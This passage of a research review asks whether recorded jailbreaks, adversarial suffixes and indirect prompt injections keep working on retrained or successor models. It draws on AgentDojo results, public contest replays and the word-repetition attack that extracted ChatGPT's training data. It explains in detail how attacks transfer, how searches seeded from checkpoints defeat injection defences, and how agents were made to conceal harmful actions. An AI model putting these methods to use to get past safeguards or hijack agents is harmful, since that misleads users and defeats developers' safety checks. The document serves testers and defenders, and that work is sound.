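Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a more demanding task. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent handles email, bank transfers, travel bookings and workplace messages. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a specified unauthorised action. Ordinary code checks whether the agent took that action, such as sending an email or transferring money, so the results aren't affected by the errors of an AI judge.

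The researchers optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, some for a single task and others to work across many tasks. They sent the strings unchanged to seven other models, using 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They kept only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Like retention, the percentages in brackets are each rate divided by the rate on Qwen3-4B.

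| Model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% (40%) | 36.0% (76%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% (40%) | 29.6% (62%) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% (35%) | 22.3% (47%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% (3%) | 7.7% (16%) |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% (under 4%) | under 2% (under 5%) |

Strings kept a third to three quarters of their success within the Qwen family and nearly always failed outside it. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training hinder transfer more than differences in size, since a Qwen model almost sixty times larger than the source was still vulnerable.

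Some of the apparent transfer within the family may come from the attacker's instruction and not from the optimised tokens. Each planted text stated the attacker's goal in plain words, with optimised tokens before and after it. The plain words alone worked about a quarter of the time in the workplace-messaging tasks on Qwen3-4B and about a fifth of the time in banking, though almost never in the other two areas. The table could also understate retention, because the 61.3 percent is too high if it comes from the same runs that the researchers used to pick the strings.

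More importantly for retraining, the Qwen3 models all belong to one generation, so the 76 percent doesn't measure what will be left when the next generation replaces it.

### Retraining the same model

Tests closer to actual retraining are smaller. *Snare* (2026) compared models before and after LoRA, a light form of retraining that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. Suffixes transferred much less well between the two versions than one might expect, given that the versions share an architecture and nearly all their weights.

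*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tests transfer between model generations, but from a newer model to an older one. A suffix optimised on Gemma 2 2B succeeded there on ten of the 22 requests used to make it. It succeeded on two with the older Gemma 1.1 2B and on none with the larger Gemma 2 9B. Retention between generations, the older model's success rate as a share of the newer one's, was therefore 20 percent, though one more success would have made it 30. A cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 95.5 percent on Gemma 2 2B instead of 45.5, but a similar retention of 24 percent.

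*One Leak Away* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It studied whether attacks found on a pretrained model still work after fine-tuning, and found that the pretrained model's internal representations already contain information about which attacks will survive. A search can use this information to favour those attacks. Strings usually stop working because ordinary searches ignore survival, so a search designed for it could produce more durable ones. The result concerns fine-tuned copies of a known model, which share most of its training, and finding strings that also work on a developer's next flagship model is harder.

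### What predicts whether a suffix carries over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties of the suffixes that transfer. For each of four open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

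Their main measurement uses the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal representation of harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to the representation of a harmless prompt makes a model refuse, and that removing it from a harmful prompt makes refusal less likely. If *r* is the refusal direction, *a*(*p*) is the representation of the request alone and *a*(*p* ‖ *s*) is the representation with the suffix attached, then

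push = ⟨*a*(*p*), *r*⟩ − ⟨*a*(*p* ‖ *s*), *r*⟩

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. A large push means that the suffix moves the request away from what the model treats as grounds for refusal. The researchers also measured how closely the bare request aligned with the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the representation in other directions.

A logistic regression on these measurements adjusted for how often each request and suffix succeeds in general. Push had a significant positive effect on all four models. Increasing it by one standard deviation, with the other measurements at their averages, multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other three. Requests that aligned more closely with the refusal direction were harder to break on three of the models. Movement in other directions raised the odds of success on two models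 and lowered them on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5 percent of the variation, so a suffix made for one topic isn't confined to that topic.

These results concern transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between models, using one pair in both directions with 9,900 combinations each way. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the pattern held, and each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measurement had a significant effect. The researchers attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left the regression almost no variation to explain.

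Transfer failed in the direction that resembles retraining. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two models, and suffixes transferred from it to the other model more readily than the reverse. A new generation usually has stronger safety training than the old one, so a recorded string normally has to transfer from a less aligned model to a better aligned one. Push also depends on a particular model's refusal direction. A tester needs a new model's weights to calculate push for it, and someone with the weights could run the attack instead.

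The researchers also tried to change transfer deliberately. When they reworded requests, wordings closer to the refusal direction were only slightly harder to break, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They then changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push. At the best of six settings, success rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Favouring movement in other directions raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. Picking the best of six settings exaggerates gains like these, and some settings did worse than the ordinary search. The experiments support push as part of the explanation, but they took place within single models and don't test whether suffixes transfer to a successor.

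### The string and the search that found it

A search method may still work after the strings it produced have stopped working. Zou and colleagues ran GCG directly on the Llama 2 7B chat model and found a suffix that worked on 84 percent of requests that were not used to find it. Meade and colleagues found that strings from this model failed on the 13B version. A tester who had only the strings would have called the attack obsolete on the larger model, where someone with the method could have run a new search.

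Rerunning the search also takes fairly little compute. In the AgentDojo study, a search for a single task took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, and a search across many tasks took about 22 hours. The exact search procedure also makes little difference. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided suggestions with random ones, the success rate on two of the four task areas was about 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for the original. Both versions needed the model's probabilities to score candidates, and companies with closed models don't normally give outsiders those probabilities in full.

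Rerunning the search from scratch can also fail, even when working strings exist. Yang and colleagues studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. They applied each defence to three open models and ran a harmless test in which the planted text asks the model to print a particular word. A standard GCG search against the finished models often had a success rate near zero. The researchers then found a string that worked on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during retraining. They started the next checkpoint's search from that string and continued this way to the final model. Success rose to as much as 100 percent against StruQ and 96 percent against SecAlign. With a different search method, the rate rose from 0 to 80 percent.

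A string that no longer works is still a good starting point for a search because neighbouring checkpoints have very similar weights, so a string that breaks one is probably close to a string that breaks the next. Part of the gain could come from extra searching, since the seeded search also runs on every checkpoint along the way. The developer has the checkpoints between two commercial generations, but an outsider with last year's string does not, and the two generations may differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do. Yang and colleagues propose the method as an audit before release, and they found that attackers without the checkpoints could exploit the same weaknesses.

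Another way to keep the method and discard the string is to train a program that writes new suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) compared two such generators with a fixed GCG suffix that had been optimised on several models. On a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the fixed suffix succeeded on 12 percent of requests, while the generators succeeded on 93 and 96 percent within 200 attempts. On GPT-4, the fixed suffix never worked, and the generators reached 6 and 12 percent. The 200 attempts explain some of the difference, but measuring how much would require an undirected search of the same size. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 34 to 47 percent for single suffixes on an earlier GPT-3.5. The fixed suffix's lower rate would be expected if such strings become less effective on newer model versions, although the two studies may have used different strings, requests and judges.

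A model that resists replayed strings can still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. GCG strings from small open models succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on GPT-5 in the main AgentDojo experiment. Hofer and colleagues also tested a search in which one language model writes readable attacks and revises them after seeing GPT-5's replies. These attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, but over four separate searches they succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the task combinations.

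### Are some suffixes universal?

In most of this literature, a "universal" suffix is one that works for many requests on the same model. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. Every test used the model on which the suffix was made, so these results don't show whether the suffixes would still work after retraining.

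Some papers claim universality across models. *SlotGCG* (2026), whose search also chooses where in the prompt to put the tokens, reports strong transfer from Vicuna 7B to other models and compares its results directly with those of 2023. *TAO-Attack* (2026) shows how much such claims depend on the target. Its suffix, also from Vicuna 7B, succeeded on 82 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers Vicuna was trained to imitate, but success rates were low for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash. Success against an old model, even with a new search method, may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

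In the AgentDojo results, strings optimised over many tasks transferred better than strings optimised for one task, both to larger Qwen models and to Gemini. A string that has to work in many situations can rely less on the details of any one of them, and this seems to help a little when the model changes too. Hofer and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers that report better transfer to closed models. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr) trains a model to generate suffixes, and *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard) uses a search without gradients that can work across tokenizers. Both improve the method of finding strings, but this doesn't show whether a particular string would still work after the next retraining. A tester should assume that it won't until a replay shows otherwise.

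### What a failed string still tells a defender

A string that no longer works is still useful in regression tests like the ones OpenAI ran for GPT-6 Astra. But its failure is weak evidence of safety, as shown by the jump in attack success from near zero to 96 percent on SecAlign.

A developer with access to the weights can learn more by looking inside the model while it refuses. If an old suffix still moves the request far from the refusal direction, the model may be close to failing, and a search starting from that suffix would be worth running. This is an inference from the work of Ball et al. and Yang et al., who didn't test old strings as a warning sign in this way.

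Studying a large collection of strings can also reveal the mechanism behind them. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate the model's processing at the last tokens before the reply and largely crowd out the harmful request. Suffixes that did this more strongly worked on more requests. The main findings also held on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with new strings made for each, so the same mechanism appeared in three model families. Weakening the mechanism at least halved the attacks' success and did little harm to the model's ordinary performance.

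Blocking the exact string is not the best use of the record because, like matching a file hash in malware detection, it misses even a slightly altered copy. *AnchorRep*, which changes how the model represents attacks internally, cut the success rate of suffixes on new requests from 51.3 to 1.8 percent on Mistral 7B. This result would be more reassuring if a new search starting from the old suffixes also failed.

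## Prompt-level findings: whole prompts and templates

The second tester recorded a paragraph of ordinary English that made the assistant reveal the secret word. A new model has different weights, but it has learned the same language, so the paragraph might still work where a meaningless string would fail. Anyone can check by pasting it into a chat window. The organisers of two public contests sent thousands of successful prompts unchanged to other models, including a few that nobody had attacked in the contest.

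### The 2026 contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that Gray Swan AI ran with several AI companies and government institutes, including NIST's AI centre. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. All the attacks were indirect prompt injections, which NIST also calls agent hijacking.

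Each participant wrote text that an AI agent would come across while working, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools such as a mailbox or home controls, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The participant's text, planted in a marketing email, must make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read.

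In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Seven others required only the action, and two depended only on the answer. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model scored the answer against written criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also passed the check on the answer. A newer model that still obeys the planted text but mentions it to the user would therefore usually count as having resisted the attack.

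The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate is therefore 3.2 percent of all attempts, or 12.8 percent of submissions. The organisers asked companies to switch off external filters, which makes the contest less realistic but more useful for studying retraining, because a failed attack is more likely to reflect the model itself.

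Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

### Replaying the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues built a replay set of 2,679 attacks by taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They sent each attack once to each of the 13 contest models, including the one it came from, and to two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Models that cannot process images received only the 2,449 attacks that did not require image processing.

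In this test, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model's rate was 36 percent of the older model's. If the attacks were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for that ratio would be 32 to 39 percent, but many share a template, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The 36 percent figure compares how vulnerable two generations are to the same mixed collection of attacks. It doesn't measure retention, which requires a set of attacks recorded on the old model. Only 344 of the 2,679 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others had broken other models, so they were already transfers when they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

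The 344 attacks also raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, since participants had already seen them work on that model. This can't explain the whole drop. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other 2,335 would still have worked 37 percent of the time, more than twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro.

Attacks found on the target model itself matter much more when that model is robust. About 67 attacks, or 2.5 percent of the set, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants had found 44 of the set's attacks on Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of these worked again. At least 22 of the 67 successes therefore came from Opus 4.5's own attacks, and attacks found on other models worked on it at most 1.7 percent of the time.

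To measure retention properly, a tester would divide the success rate of the 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro by their success rate when rerun on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was around half or better. If the 344 attacks did no better on Gemini 3 Pro than the rest of the set, retention would be about 32 percent or less. It could be higher, because models from one family tend to share weaknesses, or lower, because attacks from easily broken models generally did badly on stronger ones.

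Dziemian and colleagues also ran each attack only once on each model, which they acknowledge is unreliable for individual attacks, as the failed reruns show. A tester who wants to know whether a particular attack still works should send it several times.

The reasoning setting may also affect how often prompts work. The set worked 35 percent of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30 percent on the version with reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the model more robust. If so, a tester who replays an old prompt with a different reasoning setting could mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of retraining.

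### Attacks that broke the most robust model

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first broken.

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
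| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models in 44 to 81 percent of tries, but none of the 276 attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler approaches.

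The pattern could also arise if prompts differed only in strength and each model took a certain strength to break. A prompt strong enough to break Opus 4.5 would then usually break the other models too, while most prompts that break Qwen would be too weak to break Opus. The 2025 contest produced the same pattern, and its organisers proposed using transfer as a rough measure of an attack's strength, which fits this simpler explanation.

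The 2026 data may exaggerate the effect. Only 44 attacks were recorded against Opus 4.5, so each of their transfer rates is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way. Participants could also develop a prompt on an easier model and then use it on a harder one, so some attacks recorded against Opus may already have worked elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this reuse could inflate transfer rates.

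The choice of scenarios may also matter. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios in the main rounds. If those scenarios were easy on every model, attacks from them would do well on every model, however good the prompts were. Comparing attacks from Opus and Qwen within the same scenarios would separate the effect of scenario difficulty from that of prompt quality.

Whatever its cause, the asymmetry makes many old records less likely to stay predictive. Like a recorded string, a recorded prompt normally has to transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one, the direction in which the contest's attacks did worst. A prompt that broke the most robust model of its day is a much better candidate for replay than one that broke an easy target, so the record should include every model on which the tester tried the prompt.

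The results also show that a readable prompt written against a weak model can fail on a strong one about as completely as a meaningless string. Participants' attacks on Qwen3 VL worked about 1 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5. In the AgentDojo study, strings that a program had optimised on a small Qwen model worked less than 2 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5. The tasks and judges differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the two kinds of attack.

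### One template in 63 versions

The replay used whole prompts, each in the scenario it was written for. To find templates that also worked in other scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. They linked successful attacks whose similarity exceeded 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios.

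The largest group had 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. These attacks presented the planted text as the control panel of a simulated world, so that the agent would treat it as having special authority. Each of the next three groups, which had between six and 18 attacks, also came from a single participant.

This is good evidence that a template can work for requests other than its original one and on several companies' models, but weaker evidence of how often it works. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and 63 successful submissions cover at most a third of them. The participant may have tried the other combinations and failed, or never tried them. To measure the template's success rate, someone would have to fill the slot for every scenario and send each resulting prompt to every model.

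The 63 attacks also show why a count of successful prompts can be misleading. The organisers removed exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, but counted a version with one changed word as a separate attack. If retraining makes a model resist this template, dozens of recorded attacks may stop working at once. A tester could then report that a large share of old findings had disappeared, when the model had only learned to resist one template.

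Nine participants contributed the fifth group's 19 attacks, which begin with harmless material and then introduce the malicious instruction. The participants may have copied a known technique or arrived at it independently. The attacks covered nine models but only three scenarios, and they resemble each other less closely than those in the largest group. The group could be classed as either a loose template or a narrow strategy, because a similarity score alone doesn't determine where templates end and strategies begin.

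The 2025 contest provides a rare measurement of one template on two successive models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template with a slot for the harmful task. The template worked for 58 percent of the forbidden behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50 percent on its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also worked for 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33 percent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

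These models are now old. The organisers chose this template as an example because it worked so widely, so it probably lasted better than most. The contest had 44 behaviours, so the gap between 58 and 50 percent is three or four behaviours. Still, the new generation clearly didn't make this template obsolete.

### The 2025 contest's replay

The organisers of the 2025 contest also built a replay set. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, then took up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest.

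With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on close to 100 percent for most models. The attacks also worked well on the two models that participants had never been able to attack.

The 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro is the success rate of a single old attack, while the much higher 2025 figure is the share of behaviours for which at least one of several attacks works, so the two aren't directly comparable. If ten attacks each had a 16 percent chance and succeeded independently, at least one would work 83 percent of the time. Attacks that share a template don't succeed independently, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a collection of old prompts can remain dangerous long after most of them have stopped working.

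The contests also differed too much for a direct comparison of their results to measure any improvement in models over the year. The 2025 set included direct as well as indirect attacks, and most of the 2026 scenarios required concealment, unlike those of 2025.

When the organisers plotted the 2025 robustness results against release date, they found only limited progress, so a later release date was not a reliable sign of robustness. They also found large differences between models of similar ability. For example, attacks from other models worked especially often on o3-mini, while o4-mini, which had similar capabilities, had a substantially different success rate. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou says 15 to 50 percent of attacks transfer to other models. That range is too wide to help much in predicting whether an attack will work on a particular successor.

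### Tests on successive versions

The contests compare many models at a single point in time. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) instead followed three model families, GPT, Llama and Qwen, through successive versions, and later extended the study to models as recent as Qwen3. For jailbreaks, they combined a set of forbidden questions with three automated methods. GPTFuzz randomly changes templates written by people. PAIR uses a language model to write attacks and revise them after seeing the target's replies. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of revision at once.

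GPT-4 judged the replies. The table gives the share of requests that each GPT version refused, so a higher number means a more robust model. All of these versions date from before 2025.

| Version | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
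| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o improved with each version, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not. GPT-3.5 became much more robust in November 2023 and lost most of the gain two months later. GPT-4 refused 53.7 percent of GPTFuzz prompts in January 2024 but only 13.7 percent in April. A tester who had replaced an old template collection after the January version would have missed that drop.

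The plain questions in the table are the baseline for judging each attack. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused TAP's prompts more often than the same questions without any attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the unchanged request the same settings and number of attempts as the attack. Without that comparison, a change in how often a model answers plain harmful questions can look like a change in how well an attack works.

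Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not consistently improve robustness. Their Llama results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they mix base models, which have had no safety training, with chat models. The first Llama 7B, a base model, supposedly refused 97 percent of the plain questions, but it more likely gave useless replies that the judge did not count as harmful.

The results for the chat versions alone are mixed. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate rose for PAIR and TAP and fell for GPTFuzz. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, it rose for GPTFuzz and PAIR and fell for TAP, and the average over the three methods stayed at 54.8 percent. In the Qwen family, newer versions of the 7B model resisted attacks better, while the newest 32B model refused more plain questions than its predecessors but did worse under attack.

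The researchers also retrained one model, Qwen2 7B, on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour, which removes some of the uncertainty about what changed between versions. Its refusal rate rose from 31 to 81 percent for plain questions, from 17 to 86 percent for PAIR, and from 16 to 91 percent for TAP. For GPTFuzz, it rose only from 14 to 44 percent, so more than half of the template-based attacks still got through.

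This result comes from one small model and one training set, and the training also reduced accuracy on a simple task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, from 84 to 52 percent. But the result suggests that general safety training can stop most plain requests and still leave many templates working. A developer who checks only plain requests after retraining would overestimate the improvement.

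### Fixed prompts and renewed searches

Huang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion after attacking 12 models, four Llama and eight GPT, with 60 harmful questions and 11 jailbreak methods. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was especially clear within a model family.

The results probably disagree mainly because the teams sent different kinds of prompts to the models. Huang and colleagues prepared 660 attacks in advance, using Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini when a method needed a model to attack. Their test on newer models is therefore close to a replay of prompts that fit older ones. Liu and colleagues used methods that can revise a prompt based on the target's reply. Their test measures whether a search method still works, and the search may produce new prompts for every model version.

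Both teams can be right, because old prompts became less effective while the methods that write prompts did not decline as steadily. Strings and the searches that found them differed in the same way, though readable prompts seem to lose their effect more slowly than the strings do.

The studies also judged replies by different criteria. Huang and colleagues accepted only complete answers to the harmful question, while Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge how harmful the reply was. Under the first criterion, a newer model that responds willingly but leaves out the harmful part would count as resisting. Several methods also scored far below their published rates because rewriting had changed the request so much that the answer no longer met the original.

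Differences in the models' abilities complicate the trend but probably don't explain it. Huang and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes had low success rates on small models because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions. Newer models are usually better at following instructions, which should make such attacks more successful. The success rate fell anyway, so the improvement in safety may be larger than it appears.

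The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Liu's team found that the GPT-4o line improved steadily against all three methods. There is less reason to expect improvement in many of their other comparisons, which involve base models or minor updates only a few months apart. To settle the remaining disagreement, someone would have to test both old and newly searched prompts on the same model versions, with the same judge.

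*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) found that three earlier attacks built on fixed templates succeeded at most 3 percent of the time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but two of them still worked more than half the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When a newer model is easier to break

Some developers' safety tests don't measure how long fixed prompts keep working. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.5 used Shade, a program that has learned to attack models. Such a program can write new attacks for each model, so a falling success rate shows that working attacks have become harder to find, but not whether old attacks still work. To interpret a headline such as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), readers likewise need to know whether the testers reused old attacks.

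A newer model can be easier to attack than a closely related recent one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under several kinds of attack. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. The success rate across the two kinds of attack that all three models faced was 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

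The difference was even larger for persuasive prompts, which the researchers sent once, without using the model's reply to improve them. These succeeded 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on Fable 5.1, about 18 times as often. On Fable 5.1, their success rate came within a percentage point of the rate for a full search that revised its prompts step by step.

It is unclear from the rates whether the new model's training or a change in the filters around it was the cause. Either way, a collection of persuasive prompts could have looked nearly worthless on Fable 5 and become useful again one version later. Testers should keep prompts that have stopped working and retest them on each new release.

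## What patches remove and what they leave

When an old prompt fails on a new model, the developer may have removed the cause or may only have blocked that prompt. Replaying the prompt gives the same result either way. If the operator of the secret-word assistant adds a filter that rejects any message containing "tell me a story", the second tester's paragraph stops working, but a colleague who asks for a film scene may still get the word.

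### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is an attack that uses it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by the researchers who did this in 2023, illustrates the difference with a database program that pastes whatever users type into its own commands. A user can therefore type a command that deletes a table. A firewall that drops every message containing the delete command stops this exploit, but the program still pastes in whatever users type, so an attacker can look for another way to do the same damage.

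The weakness behind a strategy is a vulnerability in this sense, but it is harder to locate than a faulty line of code, which a programmer can usually find. Researchers mostly have to infer a language model's weakness from the attacks that succeed, so a developer can stop every known attack without learning whether the weakness is gone.

### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes make them reproduce it word for word. ChatGPT at first seemed almost immune. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began by adapting an attack that had worked on earlier models. They tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to passages of 50 tokens or more that matched a large collection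 of web text.

The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word indefinitely. After a few hundred repetitions it often "diverged", meaning it stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 in fees and collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, including real people's contact details.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked by then. The blog post lists two easy ways to stop it: train the model to refuse to repeat a word forever, or filter out prompts that repeat a word many times. Either fix would leave two vulnerabilities in place, which are that the model can diverge and that it has memorised the text. The researchers warned that other exploits, which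 might look nothing like word repetition, could use the same vulnerabilities.

One experiment by Nasr and colleagues supports this warning. They gave models the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3.5 percent of the passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the conversational training, did so for 75 percent. The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently but had memorised the same passages. The researchers concluded that the passages came from pre-training and that fine-tuning had not erased them.

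The exploit worked only with words that the tokenizer stores as one token, and the best of these were over 100 times as effective as the worst. In 2023 it failed on every other company's production model that the researchers tried. If a tester had recorded only the prompt, the finding would have been out of date within months.

### What later work found

Divergence also appeared outside OpenAI. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), which is mainly about input filters, reports the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-5-mini, and did not try to extract any data. It also cites an earlier result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which 44 percent of 3,750 responses diverged but only 0.35 percent of the tokens produced after that point were copied training data. Divergence was therefore less specific to ChatGPT than it had seemed in 2023. The GPT-5-mini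 result is consistent with a lasting fix at OpenAI, but one small model is weak evidence.

A fix can also edit the model itself. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token affects the model like the marker that begins a new document, causing it to ignore its instructions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traced the effect in Llama 2 to a single neuron that responds both to the first token of a text and to repeated tokens. Overwriting that neuron's activity stopped the attack in the examples shown and barely changed scores on standard tests. An edit like this should stop the attack whichever word the attacker repeats, while a filter for particular prompts would not. It removes one cause of divergence, but the memorised text stays in the model.

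Later attacks extracted that text in other ways. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four newer models in August and September 2025. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs recovered 95.8 percent of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They did not need to jailbreak Gemini or Grok. They notified the four companies on 9 September, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the models.

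These are the most striking results. The team tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10 percent or less of the book. The settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues don't rank the models by risk.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested more directly whether safety training removes memorised text. Meta has released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after instruction training, so the researchers could look for the same books in both. The instruction-trained version reproduced very little. After fine-tuning on the novels of one author, Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of the text that had seemed lost, including parts of two French novels. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had almost no effect. Ordinary chatbot users don't have the fine-tuning access this attack requires, but the result confirms that the text was still in the weights.

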